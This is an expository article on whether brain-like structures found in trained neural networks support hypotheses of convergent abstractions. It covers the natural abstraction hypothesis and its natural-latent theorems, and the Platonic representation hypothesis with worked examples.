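# Brain-like structure in trained networks as evidence for universal or natural abstractions

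## Brain-like structures in trained networks and the claim built on them

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple, connected elements, whose connection strengths change during training until the program does some task well. Researchers who look inside trained networks sometimes find structures that nobody built in by hand but that neuroscientists already know from animal brains. Examples include elements that respond to edges at one particular angle, elements that track which way an animal is facing, and wiring similar to that of a fly's sense of smell. Brains and networks differ in material, history and how they learn, so the resemblance needs explaining. One popular explanation is that the world, or the problem at hand, leads very different learners to the same internal solutions, and perhaps to the same concepts.

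A learner is any system that forms internal representations from experience or selection, such as a mouse or an image classifier. An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps some information and discards the rest. The temperature of a gas, for example, leaves out the path of each molecule but still predicts a good deal about how the gas will behave. Researchers call it convergence when separately formed learners arrive at similar structures or representations.

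### What researchers compare

A network is made of units, which are crude counterparts of neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives from another unit by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, which often turns negative values into zero. The output is the unit's activity. Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes some examples, a formula measures the error in its output, and an algorithm slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. This process repeats many times.

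In *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network to keep track of a heading. Their set-up illustrates how much the modeller specifies. The network had 100 units with random connections among them. It received a starting direction and then, moment by moment, the speed of turning, and had to give the current direction through two output units. The training penalised wrong answers and also high activity, a stand-in for the energy that real neurons use to fire. The researchers did not assign a role to any of the 100 units.

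A tuning curve plots a trained unit's activity against some property of the input, such as heading. Neuroscientists have long drawn the same plots for neurons. In vision, the usual equivalent is the receptive field, the patch and pattern of an image that drives a cell. To find the receptive fields of a network's units, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, calculated how each unit's activity changes as the pixels of a blank image change. For weak noise, this is mathematically equivalent to a standard physiological method, in which researchers show an animal random flicker and average the images that came just before a neuron fired.

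A representation is the pattern of activity across all the units at once. With 100 units, each input's representation is a list of 100 numbers, or a point in a 100-dimensional space. To compare whole representations, researchers show the same images to a monkey and a network, fit a "mapping model" that relates the two sets of responses on some of the images, and test it on the rest. An article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, describes this procedure and a warning from the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay. Her team found units that fired only when certain objects were in the picture but had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify things. A tuning curve therefore shows what a unit responds to, but not necessarily what the network uses it for.

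Interventions help with that problem. When Cueva and colleagues cut the connections from the units that held the current heading, the network stopped tracking its direction; when they restored the connections, a stable pattern of activity formed again. Researchers can also examine the weights. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues list seven tests of whether certain units in an image classifier detect curves. Some are classic tests from visual neuroscience, such as rotating the image and watching one unit stop responding as the next starts. For the last test, they set the weights by hand according to their understanding of the circuit and got units that behaved much like the originals.

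### The best-known resemblances

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered in the 1950s that many neurons in the visual cortex respond to an edge at one place and one angle. Vision networks trained on natural images learn much the same detectors in their first layer. These are Gabor filters, small striped patches that fade out towards their borders. According to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), receptive fields also grow larger and more complex from layer to layer in both the visual cortex and these networks.

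One step before the cortex, many of the cells that send signals from the eye to the brain compare the light in a small spot with the light in the ring around it. These cells have what are called centre-surround receptive fields. Lindsey and colleagues found the same kind of field in an image classifier, in a layer they had narrowed to imitate the optic nerve, and found edge detectors in the next layer.

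Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian entorhinal cortex that fire when the animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice of positions. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review twenty years of work that ties these cells to path integration, the process of tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a network to track position and found that some of its units had grid-like patterns and others were active near the walls.

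Flies and rodents also have an internal compass. In the fly, a bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the animal turns. A network that Cueva and colleagues trained to track heading developed "compass" units, which hold the bump in place, and "shifter" units, which push it in one direction or the other. The connections between the two kinds of unit are asymmetric, like those in the fly.

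The last case is more about wiring than responses. Each smell neuron of a fruit fly carries one of about 50 receptor types. Neurons with the same type converge on one cluster, called a glomerulus, and each Kenyon cell in the next large layer takes input from a handful of glomeruli, with no visible pattern. In *Evolving the olfactory system with machine learning*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021) trained a network with random all-to-all connections to classify odours, and it developed the same wiring. Its artificial Kenyon cells kept roughly 3 to 7 inputs each, compared with about 6 in the fly.

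### Four levels of agreement

These five cases are not all resemblances of the same kind. Two learners can agree at any of four levels:

1. Single-unit tuning. Individual units in one system respond to the same property, and in the same way, as individual units or neurons in the other.
2. Circuit or algorithm. The two systems go through the same steps, perhaps with similar connections.
3. Geometry of the whole representation. If each activity pattern is a point in space, the inputs that lie close together in one system also lie close together in the other.
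4. Concepts. The systems sort the world into the same categories, or summarise it with the same variables, and rely on these when they predict and act in new situations.

Suppose two animals each need to know where they are in a corridor with twelve marked spots. The first has twelve place cells, neurons that each fire at a single spot. The second has seven cells in two groups, a one-dimensional version of the grid code. Each cell in the group of three fires at every third spot, and each cell in the group of four fires at every fourth, with only one cell per group firing at any spot. Because 3 and 4 have no common factor greater than 1, each spot activates a different pair of cells, so seven cells are enough to identify all twelve spots.

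Both animals can tell exactly where they are, and both represent the same variable, so it is natural to say that they agree at the level of concepts. They differ at the level of single cells, since a cell in the first animal has one preferred spot and a cell in the second has three or four. Their algorithms are rather similar. Dorrell and Whittington explain that in the real codes, the active cell and the step taken determine which cell comes next. The second animal applies this rule once in each group.

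The geometry is where the two codes differ most. Count how many cells change their activity between two spots. In the first animal the answer is two, whichever spots one picks. In the second, four cells change between spot 1 and spot 2, but only two change between spot 1 and spot 5, since the same member of the group of four is active at both. By this measure spot 5 is more like spot 1 than its next-door neighbour is. (Real place cells and grid cells have broad, overlapping fields, which softens the contrast.)

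Similar tuning also doesn't have to mean that two systems share a concept. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, has to count the characters in a line of text to predict where the line will break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that the model represents this count with families of features that they liken to place cells. A mouse and a language model may therefore have similar tuning for position, even though the mouse is tracking its position in a room and the model is tracking a position in a line of text.

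If the vector *r*(*x*) is the activity pattern for an input *x*, applying a rotation *Q* to every pattern leaves all distances the same, since ‖*Qr*(*x*) − *Qr*(*y*)‖ = ‖*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)‖. But each unit is now a mixture of the old ones and may have quite different tuning, so the geometry does not determine how individual units are tuned.

Networks that compute the same function can also differ in their internal geometry. The simplest network with an inner layer turns *x* into the inner pattern *W*₁*x* and then into the output *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *G*, the weights *GW*₁ and *W*₂*G*⁻¹ give exactly the same output, but the inner pattern becomes *GW*₁*x*, and the distances between patterns change if *G* stretches some directions more than others. Conversely, two networks with the same *W*₁ but different *W*₂ can have identical inner patterns and behave differently. Braun,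 Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed linear networks of this kind, ran simulations of nonlinear ones, and found that either function or representation can change while the other stays the same. Robustness to noise in the weights forced the representation into a form specific to the task, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the input did not. If this carries over to brains, whose connections are noisy, then two learners with the same representation probably have more in common than the task.

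*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that similar representations guarantee similar function. The apparent conflict with the previous result seems to come mostly from a difference in definition. The paper counts two representations as similar when they are similar for the purpose of reconstructing the whole input, which implies that they are also similar for any task that can be derived from that input. This concerns what someone could read out of a representation, whereas two networks with the same inner pattern and different output weights differ in what they actually read out. Under this definition too, similar function does not guarantee similar representations, because two systems can match on a coarse task while each discards different details that the task does not need.

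### The argument

The case for shared abstractions runs roughly as follows:

1. Learners that formed separately, such as a fly, a mouse and an artificial network, arrive at the same internal structure.
2. The best explanation is that the problem they solve, or the world in which they solve it, dictates this structure.
3. So learners will also share higher abstractions, up to and including concepts.

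Jan makes a brief version of this argument in a forum post, *Neuroscience and Natural Abstractions*. The post cites orientation-tuned neurons in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques, along with similarities between brains and artificial networks, as evidence that broad principles or abstractions hold across species. Jan concedes that the details vary. In some mammals but not others, the orientation-tuned neurons of the visual cortex form pinwheels, with the preferred angle rotating around a central point.

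Premise 1 requires that the structures be the same, at some stated level, and that the learners formed separately. The second condition is hard to meet. Flies and mice had a common ancestor some 500 million years ago, so a similarity between them could be inherited from that ancestor (homology) unless there is evidence that it evolved twice. In artificial networks, a similarity to the brain could come from the choices of designers, many of whom know exactly which brain structure they hope to see. The premise therefore depends on whether training on the task produces grid cells and the smell circuit without help from the modeller's other choices, and on whether animals evolved their matching circuits independently. It also depends on whether vision networks and the visual cortex contain the same features, and on whether artificial networks become more like one another as they grow.

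Wang and colleagues explicitly draw the inference in premise 2. They conclude that the convergence of fly and mouse reflects an underlying logic, not a shared way of developing, because a network with no biological history reached the fly's wiring. But "the problem or the world" covers several possible causes, and the main accounts of convergence disagree about which matter. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world itself has low-dimensional summaries that a wide variety of learners will come to use. The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts that networks approach one shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes the weaker claim that learners share abstractions when they face similar pressures in similar environments, and may stop sharing them when these change. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) similarly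 argue in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that brains and networks align because their ecological constraints overlap. Testing premise 2 requires varying these causes separately to see whether the structure follows the statistics of the environment or physical limits such as the number of cells and the energy needed for firing.

Step 3 is the largest leap, because edges, headings, positions and odours are all close to the senses and far from concepts such as "tree" or "promise". Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the same features and circuits form across networks, a claim known as universality. They had seen this for a couple of low-level visual features, but called their evidence anecdotal and left open whether such features were the rule or the exception. One way to test the step is to check whether the higher-level dimensions that networks share also match human concepts.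 The other is to ask whether agreement between circuits is any evidence for agreement between concepts. Flies and mice have remarkably similar wiring for smell, but it is far from obvious that they share a single concept.

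## The natural abstraction view: the world supplies the shared concepts

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, learners converge on similar concepts mainly because of the world they learn from. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want), set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). People care about trees, cars and other people, but nobody knows how to define these things in terms of particles. If the structure of the physical world leads almost any good learner to notice them, an AI system would probably end up with much the same concepts as its users.

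The hypothesis combines three claims:

1. Abstractability. For most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system contains all the information that is relevant far away.
2. Human-compatibility. These summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence. A wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

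The first claim could be true without the others. There might be good summaries of the world that people don't use, or people might share concepts only because they share a kind of brain. Wentworth regards the first two claims as empirical and hopes for theorems about the third. The ideal test would use an algorithm that finds the low-dimensional summaries in any environment, which Wentworth calls a thermometer for abstractions. Researchers could then check whether people recognise those summaries.

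### What survives at a distance

A complete description of the gas in a sealed box gives the position and velocity of every molecule, which is six numbers each for perhaps 10²² molecules. Predicting how hard the gas pushes on the lid requires only three numbers: the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box.

Three numbers are enough because the motion of the molecules is chaotic. Suppose an observer knows every position almost perfectly. When two molecules collide, a small error about where they touch becomes a larger error about the directions they leave in, and the next collision enlarges it again. Soon the original measurements are useless for locating any molecule. But collisions conserve the total energy and don't change the number of molecules or the size of the box, so information about these three quantities survives. Wentworth expects that most physical systems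 likewise conserve some information and that chaos wipes out the rest.

"Far away" can mean far away in space, later in time, or on the other side of anything noisy. A gear consists of a huge number of jiggling atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the gear's angle of rotation. Billions of things, including the phase of the moon, could in principle affect a sled's speed, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets the same speed every time.

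### Why learners might converge

No learner can track everything, so each has to throw some information away. *Natural Abstractions* (Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, 2023), a long and partly critical review of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. Each of the cat's hairs has some effect on its surroundings, but noise swamps that effect before it reaches the mouse. The cat's position and direction have more lasting effects, and an animal with quite different goals would still have to track both if the cat mattered to it at all.

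How people learn words also provides some evidence for this view. Suppose a child can tell 1,000 objects apart, and a new word could refer to any set of them. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such sets, and learning whether the word applies to a given object rules out only half of those that remain, so the child would need all 1,000 answers to be sure of the meaning. Real children need a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that children must therefore rule out nearly all possible meanings before they hear the word. The meanings that remain must also be similar to the ones the speaker would consider, so that the child can learn what the speaker means.

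This is good evidence that people share abstractions, but much weaker evidence that the world is the reason, since parent and child have the same kind of brain. Artificial networks are a better test. Jenner and colleagues mention image generators that develop an internal representation of trees, and AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and came to represent some of the concepts human players use. But these systems are not fully independent of people, who took the photographs the image generators learned from and invented chess.

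The review splits the hypothesis into two parts that one could accept separately: that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, and that these abstractions are functions of redundant information, which one can recover from many parts of a system. For example, the speed of a gear is redundant because any small patch of the gear reveals it, unlike the velocity of a single atom.

The review also makes explicit the assumption that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. One learner might track a gear's rotation speed *ω* and its temperature *T*, while another tracks only some mixture *aω* + *bT*. If every choice of *a* and *b* were equally good, learners could choose from a continuous family of slightly different concepts, and two learners would have little reason to pick the same one.

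### Natural latents

Wentworth's more recent work with David Lorell turns the idea of redundancy into a theorem. It concerns latent variables, quantities that a learner infers in order to explain what it observes, as a doctor infers an infection from a fever and a cough. Alice and Bob are two agents who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Wentworth and Lorell assume two things about them:

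- Agreement on observables. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of *X*₁ and *X*₂. They may disagree about everything else.
- Mediation. Each agent's latent *L* accounts for everything that the two observables have in common. In symbols, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *L*) = P(*X*₁ | *L*) · P(*X*₂ | *L*), so an agent who knows *L* learns nothing more about *X*₂ by looking at *X*₁.

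Alice and Bob can satisfy both conditions and still use very different latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, so that she can in principle translate his into hers. The theorem is that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies a third condition, redundancy, which means that either observable alone determines the latent, so that *L* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. A natural latent is one that satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

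Temperature is the standard example. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Temperature satisfies redundancy because either state is enough to estimate it very precisely. It satisfies mediation because, once the temperature is known, one state provides almost no further information about the other.

The core of the proof is a simpler result. If *L* satisfies mediation and some other variable *R* satisfies redundancy over the same two observables, then *L* determines *R*. Each observable determines *R*, so *R* is something the two observables have in common. *L* accounts for everything they have in common, so *L* must include *R*. Alice's natural latent can serve as *R* and Bob's latent as *L*, whichever latent Bob has chosen. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

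The "only if" half follows from two latents that Bob could choose. He can use *X*₁ itself, because someone who knows *X*₁ learns nothing new about *X*₂ by looking at *X*₁ again. He can use *X*₂ for the same reason. Alice's guarantee holds for both choices only if her latent is a function of *X*₁ and also of *X*₂, which is the redundancy condition.

Real cases satisfy these conditions only approximately, so the size of the errors matters. Write H(*R* | *L*) for the average number of bits about *R* that are still missing when one knows *L*, and I(*X*₁; *X*₂ | *L*) for the number of bits that *X*₁ reveals about *X*₂ when one already knows *L*. Suppose mediation fails by at most ε_med bits, so that I(*X*₁; *X*₂ | *L*) ≤ ε_med, and each observable leaves at most ε_red bits of *R* missing. Then

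H(*R* | *L*) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

The proof takes a few lines of information theory and is much like the one in *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*. Given both *L* and *X*₁, at most ε_red bits of *R* remain unknown. So H(*R* | *L*) is at most ε_red plus the information *X*₁ gives about *R* beyond *L*. That information can't exceed what *X*₁ gives about *R* and *X*₂ together beyond *L*, which has two parts. The part about *X*₂ is at most ε_med. The part about *R* that remains once *X*₂ is known is at most ε_red, because *X*₂ alone leaves at most ε_red bits of *R* unknown. Adding the three terms gives the bound.

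Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if each observable determines some quantity exactly and the two are independent given that quantity. The heights of a parent and child, for example, are correlated, but the only quantity that can be determined exactly from either height alone is a constant, which doesn't explain the correlation.

### A coin with an unknown bias

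Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times. Let *X*₁ be the first 500 flips and *X*₂ the last 500. Alice's latent is the bias *p*, the probability of heads, and at the start she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Mediation holds exactly, because if she knew *p*, seeing *X*₁ would not change her predictions about *X*₂.

Redundancy holds roughly, because either half of the flips gives a close estimate of the bias. If *p* is 0.6, the number of heads in 500 flips has a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 11, so the estimate from each half is typically within about 11/500 ≈ 0.02 of the true bias. Alice might see 306 heads in the first half and 295 in the second, which would give her estimates of 0.61 and 0.59.

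Bob has never heard of bias. His latent could be the odds of heads, a physical model of the coin's shape, or even a list of the first 500 flips. As long as it mediates between the two halves and leads to the same predictions as Alice's, one can calculate a good estimate of the bias from it, for example by counting the heads in the list.

No finite number of flips determines every digit of *p*, so Wentworth and Lorell calculate how many bits the estimate must capture for a coarser quantity. They take two batches of 1,000 flips and consider the median of the first batch, which is whether heads or tails came up more often. The first batch determines this exactly, while the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits missing, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. Since the bias mediates exactly, ε_med is 0 and the bound on the missing information is 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. The median carries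 about one bit of information, so any latent that Bob could use must supply at least 88% of it.

The median is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. A batch with 900 heads and a batch with 550 have the same median but lead to very different predictions about the next batch. The bias does mediate, but it isn't perfectly redundant. After 500 flips, another 500 shrink the likely error in *p* by a factor of √2, a gain of log₂√2 = 0.5 bits. The two halves share only about 3.4 bits, so half a bit is a noticeable error even in this favorable case.

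Latents such as *p*, which the data never completely determine, are called stochastic, while the theorem needs deterministic ones. In *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026), Lorell used large language models to prove that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is also a deterministic one whose total error is at most 1,771 times as large. The proof-checking language Lean verified the proof, and other contributors have since reduced the factor to 96. For the coin, the stochastic errors total 1 bit (none for mediation and 0.5 for each half), so the upper limit on the deterministic error is 96 bits, which is useless because the halves share only 3.4 bits. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true factor is around 2, which would make the result much more useful.

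### When the predictions differ

The theorem tolerates small failures of mediation and redundancy, but some small disagreements about the observables break it, as Wentworth and Lorell had already found in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). For example, a cable might take in a million random bits at one end and put out a million bits at the other. Alice is almost certain that the cable works and the output equals the input, but she allows a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance that it is broken and puts out unrelated noise. Bob reverses these probabilities.

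Alice's and Bob's predictions are only about 50 bits apart by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so roughly 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them of the other's view. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he thinks the two ends have nothing in common.

One might answer that Alice and Bob don't agree in any ordinary sense, so it's no surprise that their concepts differ. A realistic agent might also keep "working" and "broken" as separate hypotheses, each with its own latent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest constructing the latents differently. Alice's and Bob's latents would still differ by about a million bits, but the two agents would agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the cable. They proved that a version of this construction works in general, though the error bound grows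 with the number of observables.

The assumption of equal predictions is probably the hardest to satisfy outside mathematics. A mouse and an artificial network don't assign exactly the same probabilities to anything, so the theorem in its exact form never applies to them. It could still be a good guide where both predict well, but only in a version that tolerates the kinds of disagreement real learners have.

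### Gaps in the theory

Jenner and colleagues agree that abstractions are worth studying and that the universe has good summaries at large distances. They mainly object that the theorems give little support to the claims people care about. None of the theorems shows that any class of learners will adopt natural abstractions, that these abstractions are discrete, or that the summaries have few dimensions. Wentworth had described the claim about low dimensions as basically proven, but conceded after the review that this was too strong.

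Another problem is that information theory does not account for how a learner stores information. A one-way permutation, for example, scrambles a message in a way that is easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message determines the original, so it contains the same information, but nobody could read it. Under the theorem, Bob could count as having Alice's concept even if it were stored in a form that neither of them could ever find. Wentworth accepted this criticism too and said that encoding had become a main focus of the work, but the 2025 theorem is still entirely about information.

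The result also depends on how one divides the world into observables. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. If we describe them by their two positions, the information about which side they are on is redundant, because either position is enough to determine it. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Only the centre of mass determines the side, so the redundancy disappears even though the particles haven't changed.

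Wentworth replies that physical interactions are local, which strongly favours one way of dividing up the world. A learner's senses receive information from patches of space and don't normally mix the states of distant patches into one signal. Jenner was doubtful, because the centre of mass of a large group of particles is a reasonable variable and mixes all their positions. The reply is more convincing for vision, where neighbouring receptors sample neighbouring points, than for smell, where a single sniff mixes chemicals from many places.

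Some of the review's objections are weaker now than they were in 2023. The reviewers objected that the theorems dealt with infinite limits, whereas a gear's speed matters a few feet away and is irrelevant in another galaxy. They also found only rough proof sketches for the claims about latents. The 2025 theorem has a full proof and explicit error bounds for two finite observables. The shortage of experiments was a more serious complaint, because Wentworth considers the hypothesis mainly empirical. The project had produced no major test almost two years after he announced it, and the reviewers thought that researchers who simply looked inside networks were making more progress on the question.

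### Which learners, and which abstractions?

The hypothesis is about "most" cognitive systems or "a wide variety" of them, but nobody has defined the class. At the time of the review, Wentworth suggested defining it as distributed systems produced by local selection pressures. This would cover brains and trained networks, but it's still vague. Without a definition, it is hard to say what would count against the hypothesis, because a defender can explain any failure to converge by calling the learner an exception.

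Some critics go further and argue that when learners share abstractions, it is almost always because the learners themselves are alike. Suppose two systems have the same goals and explore the same world through identical cameras, except that one camera is black-and-white. Only the system with the colour camera forms an abstraction for "blue". Defenders would presumably reply that this tells us about cameras and not about whether blue is natural. But the critics can make the same argument using differences in memory, physical constraints and goals. If defenders dismiss every such case, the hypothesis is reduced to the claim that similar learners in similar environments form similar abstractions, which is close to the convergent abstraction hypothesis.

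The theorem fits the camera example quite well, because it requires Alice and Bob to agree only about the observables in question. The two systems can make the same predictions about patterns of light and dark, so they can share latents for shapes and movements. The theorem does not guarantee that they share latents for colour.

Goals pose a harder problem for the natural abstraction view. The critics imagine a board of 6 × 6 pixels, each black or white at random. A player can flip one pixel at a time. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, while another scores points for a white rim around a black square. Neither has enough memory to learn what to do for every pixel separately, so the first learns to divide the board into top and bottom, and the second into rim and middle.

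If the pixels start out independent of one another, no part of the board carries information about any other part, and the only natural latent is the empty one. A defender can therefore say that none of these four categories was natural. This is consistent, but the players do use these abstractions because of what they want, so a theory of natural latents would leave out some of the concepts that guide real behaviour.

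Defenders have two better replies. The first is that a learner would need vastly more data or computation to do without natural abstractions, so nearly all highly capable learners will use them. The second is that different learners may use different subsets of the same discrete set of abstractions. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they would learn it almost immediately if they moved somewhere snowy. This second reply is testable, because it implies that researchers who looked inside many learners should repeatedly find the same limited set of variables, with few arbitrary mixtures such as *aω* + *bT*.

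### From latents to learners and brains

The theorem covers what someone could compute from Bob's latent if it mediates, not what Bob himself computes. If Bob keeps a list of 500 flips, anyone can work out the bias by counting, but Bob may never do so. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect real learners to compute the natural latent. It is the smallest summary that mediates, so a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel will tend to find it. It is also the largest summary that every observable reveals, so it suits a system that has to keep working when one input fails. Both arguments are plausible, but they are intuitions about optimised systems, and the paper doesn't prove them.

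Treating brain-like circuits as examples of natural abstractions is a further step. Heading looks like a promising candidate. In a familiar room, the left and right halves of an animal's view each reveal which way it is facing, and if its position is fixed, heading accounts for much of what the two halves have in common. But the network that Cueva and colleagues trained received no views of a room. It was trained to report the current direction, so it had to represent heading whether or not heading is a natural latent.

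The edge detectors in image classifiers are better evidence in this respect, because classifiers are not trained to report edges. An edge that crosses two neighbouring patches of an image can often be recovered from either patch, which is roughly what redundancy requires. Mediation is more doubtful, because the patches also share colour, texture and lighting. Even if edges met both conditions, the theorem would not predict the striped Gabor filters that brains and networks use to detect them, because it does not constrain how a learner encodes a latent.

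The fly's smell circuit hardly fits the natural abstraction view. Its striking feature is the wiring of its Kenyon cells, but the fly doesn't infer that wiring from the odours it meets, so the wiring isn't a latent variable.

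## The Platonic representation view: capable networks approach one model of reality

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that learners will share particular variables, such as the speed of a gear. The Platonic representation hypothesis is about the geometry of a whole representation, meaning which inputs a network treats as similar, and how similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that networks trained with different objectives, and on data as different as images and text, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality".

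The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall and mistake them for the world. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks recover more of the world behind them as they become more capable. The main evidence is that larger and more capable vision and language networks are more alike in which items they represent as similar.

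The hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that all networks that perform well represent the world in much the same way. Machine learning researchers call this the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. The second is that this shared representation reflects the reality behind the data. The first claim could be true without the second, for example if all networks failed to represent the same aspects of reality.

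### Kernels

Huh and colleagues describe a representation by its kernel, a table of the similarity between every pair of inputs. A network responds to an input *x* with a list of activities, *f*(*x*). The kernel's entry for two inputs is the dot product of their lists, *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = ⟨*f*(*x*ᵢ), *f*(*x*ⱼ)⟩, which is calculated by multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose a network with two units responds to a dog with (3, 1), to a wolf with (3, 2) and to a teapot with (−1, 3). The entry for dog and wolf is 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11, and the entry for dog and teapot is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0.

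The kernel determines all the distances between activity patterns, but it doesn't depend on how the individual units are tuned, so researchers can use it to compare a vision network with a language network. They take a set of captioned images, calculate one kernel from the vision network's responses to the images and another from the language network's responses to the captions, and check whether the two kernels are alike.

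### From hidden events to a shared kernel

The paper supports the hypothesis with a derivation for an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. Learners have access only to observations of these events, such as pictures or words. The derivation assumes that observation is bijective, meaning that the same event always produces the same observation and different events produce different ones.

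Imagine a coach trip past cows, tractors, ships and gulls. A camera takes a picture of each thing and a narrator writes down its name. Here is how often each combination occurs among 64 pairs of events that are close together in time:

| | Cow | Tractor | Ship | Gull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Tractor | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Ship | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Gull | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Each kind of event makes up a quarter of the total, so if neighbouring events were unrelated, every cell would contain 64 × ¼ × ¼ = 4. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the departure from chance:

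PMI(*a*, *b*) = log₂ [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))].

Two cows appear together twice as often as expected by chance, so their PMI is log₂ 2 = 1. A cow and a tractor appear together as often as expected, so their PMI is 0. A cow and a ship appear together half as often as expected, so their PMI is −1.

A network trained on the pictures by contrastive learning receives pairs of pictures, some from neighbouring moments and some picked independently, and learns to classify each pair as one kind or the other. If there are two neighbouring pairs for every independent one, then by Bayes' rule the odds that a pair of cows are neighbours are 2 × 2, or 4 to 1. For a cow and a tractor the odds are 2 to 1, and for a cow and a ship they are even. The base-2 logarithms of these odds are 2, 1 and 0, which equal the PMI plus a constant of 1.

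The network must express its log odds as the dot product of its responses to the two pictures. If it learns the task perfectly, its kernel must therefore contain 2 for each thing with itself, 1 for cow with tractor and for ship with gull, and 0 elsewhere. All four response vectors then have the same length, the cow and tractor vectors are 60° apart, as are the ship and gull vectors, and the first pair is perpendicular to the second. Networks that learn the task perfectly can differ only by a rotation or reflection of this whole arrangement.

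A second network learns from the narrator's words. Because each event has its own picture and its own word, the words co-occur in exactly the same pattern as the pictures. The second network therefore ends up with the same kernel, although it has never seen a picture. In symbols, for pictures *x* and words *y* of the hidden events *z*,

⟨*f*_X(*x*ₐ), *f*_X(*x*_b)⟩ − *c*_X = PMI(*z*ₐ, *z*_b) = ⟨*f*_Y(*y*ₐ), *f*_Y(*y*_b)⟩ − *c*_Y,

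where *c*_X and *c*_Y are constants.

Dot products can't reproduce every table. If cows usually appeared next to tractors and rarely next to other cows, the cow and tractor vectors would need a larger dot product with each other than each has with itself, which is impossible for two vectors of equal length. Huh and colleagues therefore assume that the world is smooth enough, meaning that events recur near themselves sufficiently often.

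They also tried the idea on colours. They counted how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other in a collection of small photographs, and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that those with high PMI were close together. They made similar arrangements from the distances between 20 colour words in two language networks. After rotation, all three arrangements looked roughly like a standard colour space designed to match the differences people perceive. The photograph arrangement came from the counts, without a vision network, so it is evidence that the images contain the information, but not that networks extract it.

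The derivation applies to contrastive learners, whereas most large language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. Huh and colleagues cite work suggesting that predictive learners pick up co-occurrence relations too. Even contrastive learners may agree less than the derivation implies. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified model that, given large samples, learners with different contrastive objectives agree on how the distances rank but not on the distances themselves. Two such learners would both place the cow nearer to the tractor than to the ship, but they could disagree about how much nearer.

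### Three pressures towards agreement

The derivation describes the endpoint for ideal learners with unlimited data. Huh and colleagues propose three reasons real networks would approach a common endpoint as they grow.

The first is that more tasks leave fewer solutions. A network that only has to distinguish dogs from cars could rely on fur, wheels or even the background. If it must also name breeds and judge distances, most of these shortcuts fail. Cao and Yamins had already described this idea in neuroscience. Their contravariance principle is that the harder the task, the fewer mechanisms can perform it. They call one task harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second, which makes the principle true by definition. It can still guide modellers. Many different networks can tell a circle from a square on a plain background, so a researcher who wants a network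 to resemble the visual cortex should train it on a much harder task, such as recognising a thousand kinds of object in natural photographs.

However, the solutions in a smaller set can still differ from one another. As with the linear networks *W*₂*W*₁, two networks can have different inner geometries and still give the same output for every input, so adding tasks can't rule out one without the other. The contrastive derivation avoids this problem because the dot products are the output.

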